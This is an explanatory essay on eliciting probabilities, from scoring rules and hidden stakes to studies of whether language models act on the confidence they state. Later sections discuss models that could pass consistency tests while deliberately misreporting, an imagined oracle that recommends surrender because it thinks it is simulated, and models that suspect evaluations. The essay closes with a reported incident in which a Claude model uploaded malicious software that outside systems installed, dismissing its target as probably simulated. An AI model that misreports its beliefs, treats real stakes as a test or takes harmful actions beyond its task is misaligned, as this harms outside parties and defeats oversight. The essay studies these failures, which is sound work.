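These students wanted the event to happen and understated its probability, whereas the wife wanted her husband to recover and overstated it. Whether someone overstates or understates a probability depends on whether an extra dollar is worth more or less to them when the event happens, and we can't infer that just from what they hope for.

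Students without a bonus also misreported, giving numbers too close to one-half. This is safer because a report of exactly one-half pays the same whatever happens. When Armantier and Treich multiplied the payments by ten, the reports moved even closer to one-half. When the payments were hypothetical, the reports were less biased but less consistent.

In two more treatments, students could bet up to 2,000 francs on the event itself. When the bet is at even odds, the theory predicts that people with a range of middling credences will all report exactly one-half, because they adjust their bets to their beliefs and use the scoring rule as insurance. The students' reports became flatter in the middle but still tracked the real probabilities.

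### Unknown stakes

If we knew how much money the farmer would have with and without a drought, and how she values money, we could correct the bias in her reported probability. But we usually don't know her stakes. According to Armantier and Treich's summary, the economists Edi Karni and Zvi Safra proved in 1995 that no method based on the rates at which people trade money in one state for money in another can measure their beliefs without bias if the experimenter cannot observe their stakes. This holds even if the experimenter knows the person's utility function and can run several experiments.

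Suppose the farmer has a neighbour who values money as she does, will have the same wealth whether or not there is a drought, and thinks a drought is 36% likely. Both women report 36% and give the same price for any small bet on a drought.

*Elicitation of Subjective Probabilities When the Initial Endowment is Unobservable* (Jaffray and Karni, 1999) develops two kinds of procedure that try to avoid this problem by using other kinds of choices. The first assumes that utility has upper and lower limits. A huge gain would then take the farmer close to the upper limit with or without a drought, and a huge loss would take her close to the lower limit, so the difference in utility between winning and losing would be about the same in both states. The second uses her choices to estimate her existing stakes before measuring her beliefs. For instance, her caution about gambles that take place only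 in a drought would give some indication of how poor she would be in one.

Karni (1999), in *Elicitation of Subjective Probabilities When Preferences Are State-Dependent*, proposed a design for people like the wife, whose stakes are not financial. According to Tsakas (2021), in *Identification of misreported beliefs*, the design assumes that utility is bounded and reaches the person's actual belief only as the payments grow without limit. An experimenter would therefore have to pay very large sums or use hypothetical payments. Working out the person's stakes first costs less but needs a lot of data, and it does not help if the person cares about the event itself.

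### Paying in lottery tickets

Economists have had more success in removing the effect of risk attitudes. One method, the binarized scoring rule, uses the score as the chance of winning a fixed prize. A report that would have earned 84 cents under the quadratic rule instead gives an 84% chance of winning, say, $100. Because the only outcomes are winning and not winning, an expected utility maximiser wants the highest chance of winning, however much she dislikes risk.

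Karni proposed another mechanism in 2009. The person reports a probability r for the event, and the experimenter draws a random number z between 0 and 1. When z is below r, she wins the prize if the event happens. Otherwise, she wins it with a known chance of z. If she overstates her credence, she will sometimes bet on the event when the known chance was better, and if she understates it, she will sometimes get the known chance when the event was the better bet. Reporting her true credence is therefore best for her as long as she prefers a higher chance of the prize to a lower one. The binarized rule also requires that an extra percentage point be worth the same to her at any level, which the decision weights in prospect theory contradict.

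Both methods assume that the prize is worth the same whether or not the event happens. For the farmer, a $100 prize adds about 0.50 to her utility in a drought and 0.10 otherwise, so her best report under either method is still about 36%. The problem would disappear if her harvest also paid her in lottery tickets for the same prize, but no experimenter can arrange that.

Methods for eliciting probabilities can go wrong even when people have no outside stake in the outcome. A scoring rule can make honesty the best policy without making this obvious to the person answering. In *Belief Elicitation*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2020) found that people reported truthfully less often under the binarized scoring rule when they were given information about its incentives.

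### Learning each person's bias from dice

In *A truth serum for non-Bayesians*, Offerman, Sonnemans and colleagues (2009) accept that people will misreport their probabilities, so they try to correct the reports afterwards. Their method accounts for distorted probabilities and dislike of ambiguity as well as dislike of risk.

Students first gave probabilities for 100 statements about stocks. Each student saw a graph of a real share price on the Amsterdam exchange from January to June of an unnamed year, and judged how likely the price was to be in a marked range on 31 December. The students then judged 20 statements about dice, such as that a number rolled from 1 to 100 would be 25 or lower.

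In the instructions that Offerman and colleagues gave, a report of 30% earned 5,100 points if the statement was true and 9,100 if it was false. If 35 out of 100 similar statements were true, reporting 30% each time would earn 770,000 points, and reporting 35% would earn 772,500. Reporting the true frequency therefore earns the most, but a fairly large error lowers the total by only about a third of a percent.

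Some students were paid for one statement chosen at random, at 500 points to the euro. Others were paid for all 120, at 60,000 points to the euro, so both groups could earn at most €20. Another version replaced the phrase "probability judgment" with "number".

A student's reports about dice, whose real probabilities are known, can be used to correct her other reports. If she reports 65% for dice events with a real probability of 75%, we can infer that her belief is about 75% when she reports 65% for a stock. The experiment showed that the method is feasible.

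Armantier and Treich point out that the correction for a given student would depend on which dice events the experimenter used. Their own students gave the least biased reports when the event was a simple range of numbers and the most biased when it was the sum of two dice, though the probabilities were the same. They also doubt that the method can easily handle stakes. A student who owned shares in one of the companies might bias her reports about its price, but she would have no reason to bias her reports about dice, so her dice reports would not reveal the problem.

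### Asking about something else

The clinical trial that separated the wife's belief from her stakes is one example of elicitation by proxy, in which the experimenter asks about a second question that she has no stake in once the first is settled. Tsakas (2023), in *Belief identification by proxy*, gives another example that doesn't require anyone to run a trial. Suppose half of all men carry a gene that has no effect except that carriers are more likely to recover. The wife doesn't know whether her husband has it. If her bets show that she would give the gene a probability of 0.86 if he recovered and 0.46 if he did not, her credence r in his recovery must satisfy

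0.5 = 0.86 × r + 0.46 × (1 − r)

so r is 0.1, as it was in the trial.

The method requires a link between the gene and recovery, and if that link is weak, small reporting errors can change the estimate a lot. Misreporting 0.46 as 0.45 would change the estimate only from 10% to 12%. But if her true figures were 0.554 and 0.494, which also imply a credence of 10%, an error of the same size in the second figure would raise the estimate to 23%. Tsakas compares proxies to instrumental variables, which economists use to separate causes from correlations, and which cause a similar problem when they are weak.

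Sometimes knowing whether a reported probability is too high or too low is enough. Democrats and Republicans often give very different probabilities for the same political event, and they may disagree or only be exaggerating. Most drivers say they are better than average. Benoit, Dubra and Romagnoli, in *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters*, found that people like betting that they will do well at something and dislike betting that they will do badly. This would make them seem more confident in their abilities than they are.

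Tsakas proposes a test that adds one question. Suppose a Democrat has reported, under the binarized rule, the probability that her candidate will win. The experimenter then offers her a choice between two coin tosses. In the first, heads gives $10,000 to her and $10,000 to the candidate's campaign, while tails gives nothing to either. In the second, heads gives $10,000 only to her, and tails gives $10,000 only to the campaign.

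The campaign has the same 50% chance of a donation under both tosses, so her choice cannot affect the election. Only the first toss gives her her own money when the candidate is more likely to win. Suppose a dollar is worth five times as much to her if the candidate wins, and the donation would raise her credence in a win from 0.1 to 0.2. Her prize is worth 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.8 units with the donation and 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4 without it, so she prefers the first toss. Tsakas proves that, in general, a person who prefers the first toss has reported too high a probability, one who prefers the second has reported too low a probability, and one who is indifferent has reported her credence.

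The experimenter needs to know only that the donation helps the candidate, not by how much. But the donation must not matter to her in any other way. In another of his examples, an experimenter could put in a good word with an editor to raise a young economist's chance of publishing a paper. If she thought this was wrong, the test would fail. The experimenter should also pay for either the report or the coin toss, chosen at random, so that the possible donation does not distort the original report.

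### Training a model with uneven penalties

Training can produce the same tilt in a model. Suppose a developer trains a model to report the probability r that a mole is cancerous, and penalises it by 5 × (1 − r)² if the mole is cancerous and by r² if it is not. For moles with a 10% chance of cancer, the average penalty is lowest when r is about 0.36. A logarithmic penalty with the same weights gives the same answer, and so does an unweighted penalty if every cancerous example is included five times in the training data.

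The weights change the best report only if they depend on the outcome. If the developer counts every error about moles ten times as heavily as every error about chess, both w₁ and w₀ rise by the same factor and the best report remains 10%. The penalty also has to be proper before the developer adds the weights. If the weighted penalty were 5 × (1 − r) for cancerous moles and r for harmless ones, the best report would be 0 whenever the chance of cancer was below 1/6 and 1 whenever it was above.

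All of this follows from the algebra if training has fitted the model perfectly to the penalty. Real training may stop short of the best report, or the model may be unable to tell one kind of mole from another. The students in Ouagadougou shifted their reports in the predicted direction, but less than predicted. They were trying to earn money, however, so their reports are not evidence of how closely a trained model would follow the formula.

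If the developer knows the ratio is 5, they can divide the model's odds by 5 and turn 36% back into 10%. If they don't know the ratio, they can estimate it from moles that doctors have since tested. This is harder when the penalties come from human raters who dislike missed dangers more than false alarms. Nobody has written down their ratio, and it may differ from topic to topic, so a correction based on moles might be wrong for bankruptcies. For questions that nobody will resolve, a report of 36% could come from an estimate of 10% and a ratio of 5, or from an estimate of 36% and a ratio of 1.

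The farmer who reports 36% still believes 10% and could tell a friend so. We can't assume the same of a model that has only ever learned to produce the tilted number. It might keep a separate estimate of 10% that affects its other answers, or 36% might be its only estimate. The formula gives the same report in both cases, so only experiments on the model could distinguish them.

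## What language models say and what they choose

A language model, the type of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is in one way easier to study than a farmer. An experimenter can describe a patient to the model and ask for a probability, then describe the same patient in a fresh conversation and ask for a diagnosis. The model can't see the first conversation during the second, so it can't adjust the diagnosis to match the probability it gave. But nobody knows how to pay a model for accuracy, or whether it values anything the way the farmer values money.

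Researchers therefore look at whether the two answers fit together. (They do not all mean the same thing by "belief". Sun and Zhang (2026), in *From Model Choice to Model Belief*, use the term for the probability that a model will choose, say, one brand of nappies over another, which is not a credence about an outcome.)

### Two conditions on a stated probability

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, devised a test that needs no assumptions about what a model values. They ran four medical tasks (structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and colic in crying infants) on each of four model settings: OpenAI's GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning effort, DeepSeek-R1, and Meta's Llama 4 Scout. For each of 200 patients per task, the model gave a probability that the patient had the condition. In a separate conversation, it diagnosed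 the condition, ruled it out or deferred.

If the elicited probability is the belief behind the model's choices, it must contain everything those choices reveal about the patient. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of heart disease, and 30 of them have it. The model diagnoses the disease in 40 of the 100. Of those 40, 18 (45%) have it, compared with 12 (20%) of the other 60. The 30% is perfectly calibrated, but the model must have made its diagnoses using information that wasn't reflected in the 30%.

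The other condition is that choices must shift in order as the probability rises. Let qₐ(p) be how often the model takes action a with patients it rates at p, and let dₐ be how much better that action is if the patient has the disease than if not. Then for any two ratings p and p′, with p lower than p′,

Σ qₐ(p) × dₐ ≤ Σ qₐ(p′) × dₐ

The experimenter doesn't know the values of dₐ, so the model fails only if no values would explain its choices. Suppose the model always defers on the same share of patients, and diagnoses the disease in 20% of patients when it puts their risk at 20%, in 50% when it puts their risk at 60%, and in 30% when it puts their risk at 80%. No utilities can explain why it becomes more willing to diagnose as the risk rises to 60%, then less willing as the risk rises to 80%.

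An agent can meet both conditions without maximising expected utility exactly. Yamin and colleagues allow for agents that sometimes pick a slightly worse option or that dislike ambiguity. The condition about information holds even for someone who weights probabilities as prospect theory describes, because those weights still depend only on the belief. Yamin and colleagues also prove a converse, that if a model meets both conditions, some nearly rational agent that really held the elicited probabilities would produce the same data.

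All 16 pairings of a model with a task failed the condition about information. To see how much was missing, Yamin and colleagues predicted each patient's true condition from the elicited probability alone, then from the probability and the model's action together:

| | Average reduction in error from adding the action | Choices shift in order (four tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 2 clear passes, 2 unclear |
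| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | 2 clear passes, 2 unclear |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 3 clear passes, 1 unclear |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 2 clear passes, 1 unclear, 1 failure |

The reductions were small for the three stronger settings, and the averages for DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning are statistically compatible with zero. Adding the action reduced the error by 16% on average for heart disease but only 2% for fever. Nine of the 16 pairings clearly passed the condition about order, and only Llama on fever clearly failed it.

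Correcting the elicited probabilities to match the observed frequencies did not supply the missing information, because relabelling every 30% as 25% still leaves the same patients grouped together.

Yamin and colleagues also told the models that squared error would determine their score, which is the closest thing to a proper scoring rule without a payment. The answers from GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 changed about as much as they did when the same question was repeated. Llama's typically changed by about 22 percentage points, roughly twice as much as when the question was repeated. We can't tell from this which of Llama's numbers, if either, was its credence.

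### One number behind sixteen answers

A person's stated probability can be a noisy report of a fairly stable opinion. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) therefore treat a model's belief as a hidden number that each answer reflects imperfectly. They tested nine models on 500 cases in each of three domains. In one, the model decided whether to screen patients for chronic kidney disease. In another, it read transcripts of Werewolf, a party game in which players try to work out who is secretly a werewolf. In the third, it predicted the results of social science experiments.

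For every case, they collected 16 outputs: a numerical probability, two multiple-choice ratings of likelihood and 13 yes-or-no decisions. They then fitted a single number z to each case, assuming that for each decision

log odds of choosing yes = α + β × log odds of z

where β is positive, so a higher belief always makes "yes" more likely. The model is equally likely to choose either option when the right-hand side is zero, and the value of z at that point is its decision threshold.

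Smolin and Wilder inferred z from the three probability answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. They measured success by concordance, the share of pairs of cases that the prediction ranks correctly. Guessing would score 0.5. Capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and weaker ones scored much lower. For the best models, the numerical probability alone had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined.

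Interpretivists, who think that to have a belief is to behave as if one had it, should find this good evidence that capable models have beliefs. A realist could accept all the predictions and still ask whether z is a credence or, like Ruth's 0.6 for rain, a credence mixed with some extra concern.

In a further check, giving each case two hidden numbers instead of one barely improved the predictions. A second number should have helped if a model's choices depended on both a belief and a concern that varied separately from patient to patient. But the check would not detect a concern that multiplied the odds by the same factor for every patient, because this would only add a constant to the log odds of z, which a different value of α would cancel.

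Smolin and Wilder also found that a model's belief can change as it reasons. They had two models write out several lines of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability five times after each. About half of the variation in the answers for a given case came from differences between the lines of reasoning. Someone who asks for a probability in one conversation and a decision in another may therefore be measuring two somewhat different beliefs. This could explain part of the missing information in the medical tasks, since the model may have considered a symptom when reasoning about the diagnosis but not when reasoning about the probability.

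The decisions of capable models carried little further information about the truth when the analysis conditioned on the inferred belief instead of a single elicited probability. This test is more lenient, though, because the belief was inferred partly from those decisions.

### Thresholds that move with the wording

Twelve of the 13 decisions came with instructions that implied a particular threshold. For example, Smolin and Wilder told a model to screen a patient if the probability of kidney disease was at least 20%. In another version, a missed case was four times as bad as a needless screening. In a third, the model could take a bet that gained 4 points if the patient had the disease and lost 1 point otherwise. An agent that maximises expected value should say yes above 20% in all three versions. The other sets of instructions implied thresholds of 5%, 10% and 33.3%.

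GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models Smolin and Wilder examined closely, came nearest to the instructed thresholds, and its thresholds changed little with the wording. Weaker models' thresholds varied between versions of the same problem, and these models often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to follow the equivalent rule. Smolin and Wilder point out that reluctance to bet could be risk aversion, so it isn't necessarily a mistake.

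Suppose a model gives a 60% chance of disease but declines a bet that would double its stake. The results suggest that many weaker models can behave this way and still have a coherent belief. Their choices in each version still rise with one underlying number, but they don't convert that number into a decision in the way the instructions require. The belief might not be a probability, in which case the model has to translate it into one each time someone asks.

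### Betting against a stated probability

Earlier experiments found much larger gaps. In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to estimate the probabilities of future events listed on the forecasting site Metaculus. They then showed each model the market's odds and asked how much of $100 it would bet.

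The models were first offered a bet on a fair coin, to check that they could do the arithmetic. The market price implied a 25% chance of heads, and they had $100 to bet. Someone who values every dollar equally should bet all of it on heads. Someone whose utility is the logarithm of their money should bet (0.5 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25) of it, or about $33. GPT-4o and both Gemini models gave the right answers. All the others except Gemma at least bet on the right side every time.

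On real questions, each model bet on the side favoured by its own stated probability at most 79% of the time, and several strong models bet against that side more often than not. Their choices were not random, because the side they chose under one utility function strongly predicted the side they chose under the other.

Market odds are evidence, so a model might reasonably revise its estimate when it sees them. But a model that gave an event an 80% probability and moved partway towards a market price of 60% would still have a higher estimate than the market, and should still bet on the event. Reasonable revision would therefore explain smaller bets better than bets on the opposite side.

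Pal and colleagues ran two other experiments. In one they offered the models a reliable search tool, and in the other they told the models their answers were wrong. Models with low confidence should search more often and change their answers more readily. They generally did, but the relationship was moderate, and in a few cases close to zero. Across all the experiments, the consistency between a model's confidence and its actions had an average correlation of 0.51 with its task performance and only 0.17 with its calibration.

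The newer models in Smolin and Wilder's study were far more coherent. Reasoning may partly explain this, since Smolin and Wilder had the models reason before each answer, whereas one of Pal and colleagues' methods for measuring confidence allowed only a one-letter reply.

### When a wrong answer costs more

A credence should stay the same when only the stakes change, and a decision should not. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested both by letting models either answer a question or abstain. A right answer earned 1 point, abstaining earned nothing, and a wrong answer lost λ points, where λ ranged from 0.1 to 100. If a model's confidence is c, answering has an expected score of c − (1 − c) × λ, so it should answer only when

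c ≥ λ / (1 + λ)

The threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1 point, about 91% for a penalty of 10, and about 99% for a penalty of 100.

The models' stated confidence hardly changed with the penalty, as we would expect of a belief, but the models also kept answering almost every question. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, GPT-5-mini stated an average confidence of 67% under penalties of 10 or more. At a penalty of 10, answering at that confidence has an expected score of 0.67 − 0.33 × 10 = −2.63, so abstaining would have been much better.

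Wang and colleagues then applied the formula to each model's stated confidence and used the result to determine when to abstain. On a scale that adjusts for the size of the penalty, GPT-5-mini's average score rose from −0.54 to −0.09. The model's stated confidence therefore contained useful information that the model did not use in its decisions. Telling models to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference. All the models were from 2025. The result shows that a number can behave like a credence when the stakes change even if the model does not act on it.

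In Kumaran (2026), *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, four models answered questions and stated their confidence, then decided whether to give the answer to a user or abstain. Their stated confidence was more closely related to whether they stood by the answer than to whether it was correct. Stated confidence of this kind predicts the model's next decision well but is less useful for judging whether the answer is right.

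### The user's costs and the model's own

A doctor who asks a model for a diagnosis may want it to use the doctor's view of how bad a missed case is. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up on the same four medical problems, estimated the relative penalties each model seemed to assign to a missed case, a false alarm and a deferral. It treated the model's elicited probabilities as its beliefs and found the penalties that best explained its choices.

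These estimated costs explained between 61% and 82% of a model's decisions. The costs that models stated when asked directly explained only 24% to 58%, and often exaggerated how much worse a missed case was than a false alarm.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) then told the models which costs to use. The implied costs usually moved towards the user's, although some stopped short and others went too far. For GPT-5, they moved in the wrong direction in 12.5% of cases with high reasoning and 25% with minimal reasoning. Their paper, *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, summarises the result as models tending to revert to their own preferences instead of faithfully adopting the user's. That is true of many cases, but the results were more varied than this suggests.

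On some tasks, some models almost always deferred when they had only the patient's details. When Yamin and colleagues added the probability that the same model had given in another conversation, the model became more willing to make a diagnosis, as though deferring now carried a larger penalty, even though the number contained no new information about the patient. With high reasoning, all of GPT-5's decisions fitted a single set of penalties for the possible outcomes when the prompt included its own probability, up from 75% without it.

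The same thing happened when the prompt gave the correct probabilities. If these had only replaced the models' beliefs, decisions should have improved most where those beliefs were furthest wrong in ways that mattered. Yamin and colleagues instead found a weak negative correlation (−0.26) between the predicted and actual improvement. When they allowed the costs to change as well, the correlation was 0.75. Changing the number in the prompt seems to have changed the models' values as well as their beliefs, although in theory an observer can hold an agent's values fixed while changing its beliefs.

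### Separating bad estimates from bad choices

Sun and colleagues designed problems in which the experimenter knows both the correct probability and the costs. A model sees a table of past cases, each with a few yes-or-no features and an outcome. It estimates the probability of a positive outcome for a new case and, separately, chooses a label under stated costs. They divide the expected cost of its errors into two parts:

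total loss = loss from the stated probability + loss from not acting on it

Suppose the true probability is 30%, the model's stated probability is 60%, and either kind of wrong label carries a penalty of 5. The expected penalty is 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 for a negative label and 0.7 × 5 = 3.5 for a positive one. Acting on the stated 60% would mean choosing the positive label, so the first part of the loss is 3.5 − 1.5 = 2. If the model chooses the positive label, the second part is zero. If it chooses the negative label, the second part is −2 and the total is zero. In that case the model has chosen better than it would have by acting on its stated probability, perhaps because it used a different estimate when deciding.

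When they reasoned first, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Gemini 3 models made no errors at any of nine thresholds on cases with at most one feature. Losses appeared with three features and grew with five, mostly because the models' probabilities were inaccurate. Without reasoning, GPT-5.5 often made choices that did not fit its stated probabilities, even on simple problems. When Sun and colleagues gave it the probability, it chose reliably with reasoning, but without reasoning only 87% to 90% of its choices fitted the probability.

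Sun and colleagues also trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B. Rewarding it for accurate probabilities improved its probabilities, but improved its decisions in separate conversations much less. Rewarding it for good decisions improved its choices a lot but barely changed its stated probabilities, and much of the improvement disappeared when it had to state a probability before choosing. They suggest that it may have learned a shortcut to the right choice without forming a belief it could report. Training it on a mixture of both kinds of question improved both its probabilities and its decisions. So whether a model's stated probability matches the number it acts on depends partly on what its developer rewarded.

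### The reasons a model gives

The same gap appears when a model explains a choice. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, had models choose between pairs of options such as two drugs, each rated low, medium or high on efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. The model then named the feature that had mattered most. The researchers used 400 training problems, each presented in several orders, to estimate how much weight the model gave each feature, then predicted its answers to new problems from these weights.

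The weights predicted the model's choice 80% of the time but matched the feature it named only 61% of the time, compared with 25% for a random guess. When Freedman and Toni replaced durability with an irrelevant feature, such as the symmetry of the packaging, the models almost never named it. Some of the mismatch may come from errors in the estimated weights, because there is no independent record of what drove each choice. Still, studying a few hundred of a model's decisions is a better way to learn what influences its choices than relying on its explanation of one.

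### What the two conditions cannot detect

Yamin and colleagues warn that passing their tests does not prove that a model holds the belief it reports, and that a sophisticated model could pass while deliberately misreporting. Their propositions also seem to imply a more general limit, though this is an inference and not one of their findings. When there are only two states, such as disease and no disease, and the belief itself would pass both conditions, any report that always rises when the belief rises will pass them too.

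If a higher belief always produces a higher report, each report corresponds to exactly one belief. Grouping patients by report then gives the same groups as grouping them by belief, so we learn the same amount about a patient from the model's action whether we already know the report or the belief. With two states, the inequality above depends only on which of two probabilities is higher. The distorted reports put the patients in the same order as the beliefs, so they satisfy the inequality too.

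The tilted reports in the previous section are distortions of this kind. Suppose a model screens for kidney disease whenever its credence is at least 10%, as though a missed case were nine times as bad as a needless test. When reporting, it multiplies the odds by 5, so it reports 36% when its credence is 10%. An observer sees it screen everyone it rates at 36% or above and concludes that it treats a missed case as only 1.8 times as bad, which fits every choice the model makes just as well as the ninefold weighting does.

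This matters because estimates of a model's costs rely on the probabilities elicited from it. Yamin and colleagues found that random errors in the probabilities hardly affected the estimates, and that asking for probabilities after stating particular costs gave similar results. These checks make it less likely that costs in the prompt bias the answers, but they would not detect a bias that a model had learned in training and applied to every question.

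Calibration data and instructed thresholds could help, especially together. Suppose an experimenter tells the model to screen if the probability of disease is at least 20%. These are the results we would expect from four kinds of model, where each distortion multiplies the odds by 5:

| | Share of patients rated 36% who have the disease | Rating at which it starts to screen |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate belief, honest report | 36% | 20% |
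| Accurate belief, tilted report | 10% | 56% |
| Belief too high, honest report | 10% | 20% |
| Accurate belief, honest report, reluctant to screen | 36% | 56% |

Calibration data and instructed thresholds together distinguish all four models in the table. Both are needed because a tilted report cannot be distinguished from a mistaken belief using calibration data alone, or from reluctance to follow the instruction using instructed thresholds alone.

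Smolin and Wilder have, in effect, already measured the second column. Their z is on the same scale as the elicited probability, so any tilt would carry over to it and move the inferred thresholds above or below the instructed ones. GPT-5.6 Terra's inferred thresholds were close to the instructed ones, so it seems unlikely that the model was acting on estimates very different from the ones it stated, at least in those three domains. If training had shifted the estimates themselves, the thresholds would be just as close, and only calibration data would show the error.

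Those data need to come from the setting in which the model acts. *Confident at the moment of action* (2026), a study of models playing a form of chess with hidden information, points out that a model can be well calibrated without acting coherently, and vice versa. Tests on isolated positions overstated the models' performance during a game by 28 points for one model and 41 for another.

Even together, the two measurements could not tell some models apart. A model whose beliefs were five times too high in odds, and which was reluctant to screen by the same factor, would produce the same results as one with accurate beliefs and tilted reports. An experimenter could try to separate them by supplying the probability. If a model refuses to screen a patient when the prompt gives a 30% risk and a 20% threshold, the error is in its choice, not its estimate. But adding a probability to the prompt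 also changed how models traded off errors and deferrals, so they may behave differently without one.

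## When an AI system takes a weight for a forecast

The experiments on stated probabilities asked models about patients and future events. An AI system may also be uncertain about its own situation: whether the people it advises exist, whether its task is a test, or how many copies of it are making the same choice. On these questions, the number that should guide its actions can differ greatly from its credence.

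### The oracle and the farmer

In *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024), Matolcsi imagines that humanity has built a superintelligent oracle that honestly predicts what people will observe. Hostile aliens are demanding territory, and people ask the oracle how likely their President is to approve of the decision ten years later if they go to war, and how likely if they give in.

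By any ordinary calculation, the humans would win the war and the aliens' demands are unjust, so recommending war looks more likely to earn the President's approval. But the oracle reasons that simulating a short episode containing only an oracle and its observations would take little computation. There could be millions of simulated oracles facing this question for every real one, so it concludes that it is probably simulated. Someone might run such simulations to influence real oracles that reason this way. The oracle estimates that the simulators' values are probably closer to the aliens' than to the humans', so they would show it a satisfied President if it recommended surrender and an unhappy one if it recommended war. It therefore answers that surrender is more likely to win approval.

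After the aliens take over his planet, a farmer asks the oracle why it betrayed his people. When it explains, he objects that nobody who only wanted to influence oracles would simulate a poor farmer's life in such detail, and the oracle replies that this would be a good point if he existed.

Matolcsi thinks two things went wrong. The oracle lacked the evidence that the farmer's own life gave him against being in a simulation run with few resources. But the bigger mistake was to ask for a probability at all. Even an oracle that took the farmer's existence for granted might conclude that it and all the humans were in a simulation together, because simulating Earth takes few resources relative to the value of influencing a whole universe. The important question is how much depends on the decision in each case. The future of a large part of the universe depends on it if the crisis is real, and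 almost nothing does if the crisis is part of such a simulation.

We can add some numbers:

| | Simulated | Real |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle's credence | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| Chance of approval after war | 0 | 0.9 |
| Chance of approval after surrender | 1 | 0.1 |
| Value of an outcome that earns approval | 1 | 1,000,000 |

The overall chance of approval is about 0.1% after war and 99.9% after surrender. But the expected value of war is 0.001 × 0.9 × 1,000,000 = 900, while that of surrender is about 101, so the humans should fight. The oracle's credence that the crisis is real is 0.001, but the real case gets a decision weight of about 0.999.

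This doesn't mean the oracle should say the crisis is almost certainly real. The humans could instead ask how likely approval is if the crisis is real, and it would answer 90% for war and 10% for surrender. One commenter similarly proposed designing the oracle to give accurate answers to its makers in the real universe and to ignore its accuracy in simulations. Its answers would still be credences, and the humans could do the weighing themselves.

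Matolcsi applies the same reasoning to himself. He suspects that simulators would be especially interested in people who are thinking about simulations, so while writing the post he thought he was probably in a short simulation. He thought there was a decent chance that when he finished, he would see a message in the sky thanking him for his work. But he would refuse a $100 bet on it, since money is worthless to someone whose world is about to end. He bets almost as though he were in the real world, so his betting odds are a poor guide to what he believes.

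### Manipulating a simplicity prior

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano originally made this argument about Solomonoff's simplicity prior. Under that prior, simulators in a universe with a very short description could run one simulation at an easily specified place, instead of millions of copies. If it took 390 bits to specify the oracle's observations there and 400 bits to specify them on the real Earth, the simulation would get 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, times as much weight. Matolcsi thinks the two arguments are otherwise the same, and that the simplicity version distracts people with questions such as whether civilisations could arise in very simple universes.

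Several commenters doubted that the oracle could know what the simulators wanted. They suggested that the humans might have won the war and now be running simulations to push oracles the other way. If every goal is as likely as its opposite, the attempts at influence cancel out. Matolcsi replied that all simulators would at least want us to hand power to an AI that works out what simulators want and gives it to them. He also thinks a superintelligence could learn something about their values, and that even a little would be enough for the argument.

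Another commenter argued that developers would train out the tendency to take such ideas seriously, because anyone could exploit it by threatening the system with terrible consequences outside the simulation. Matolcsi agrees that training will not produce an oracle like his and regards the story as mostly a thought experiment.

Large promises can still sway a system that switches to expected values. If the simulators offered a reward worth 1,000 units for surrender, the expected value of surrendering would rise to about 1,099, above the 900 for war. Matolcsi would consider a genuine offer of this kind a fair deal and not a trick, but the oracle would still have to tell genuine offers from empty ones.

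A commenter also objected to Matolcsi's slogan that "only expected values are real". We can't calculate an expected value without first giving each world a credence, so the result still depends on the 0.001 in the table. The commenter would treat such numbers as partly chosen, like ethical values. At the time, Matolcsi thought there might be an objective measure of how real each world is, but he moved away from that view in his later posts about caring.

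### Probably a test

Developers often test AI models in simulated settings, so a model can have good reason to think that nothing it touches is real. Suppose a model deciding whether to delete some records without asking has a credence of 0.9 that it is in a test. In a test, deleting them finishes the task and gains 1 unit. If the records are real, deleting them does 100 units of harm. Asking first scores 0 in both cases.

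Deleting the records has an expected value of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 100 = −9.1, so the model should ask. It would have to be more than 99% confident that it was in a test for deleting them to be the better choice. If it had nothing to gain in a test, it should ask unless it was certain that it was in a test. The real case is only 10% likely but has a hundred times the stakes, so it gets about 92% of the weight in the decision. If someone asks the model how likely a test is, it should still say 90%.

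A model could confuse its credence with its decision weight in two ways. It might notice that it is acting as though the records were real and report only an 8% chance of a test. Researchers would think their test was far more convincing than it was. Or it might reason that a test is 90% likely and delete the records, which would be careless even if the 90% was perfectly calibrated.

Researchers do rely on what models say about whether they are being tested. The software developer Simon Willison quotes the AI company Anthropic's safety report on Claude Haiku 4.5, a model released in October 2025. Anthropic had placed the model in scenarios designed to tempt it into blackmail, attempted murder or framing someone for financial crimes. The model often said that it was being tested, so Anthropic did not trust the results as a guide to real situations. Anthropic expected that the model also suspected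 a test when it did not say so. If a model doesn't mention a test, that is therefore only weak evidence that it believes the situation is real.

### When the exercise was real

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during security exercises. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the exercises and left the models connected.

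In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote that the internet it was using was simulated. Investigators later replayed part of the transcript and asked how likely its target was to be real, and it answered 5%. They reminded it that it had said it would not take this step against a real target, and asked why it was going ahead. It called the 5% a lazy hedge and lowered the figure to 1–2% or less.

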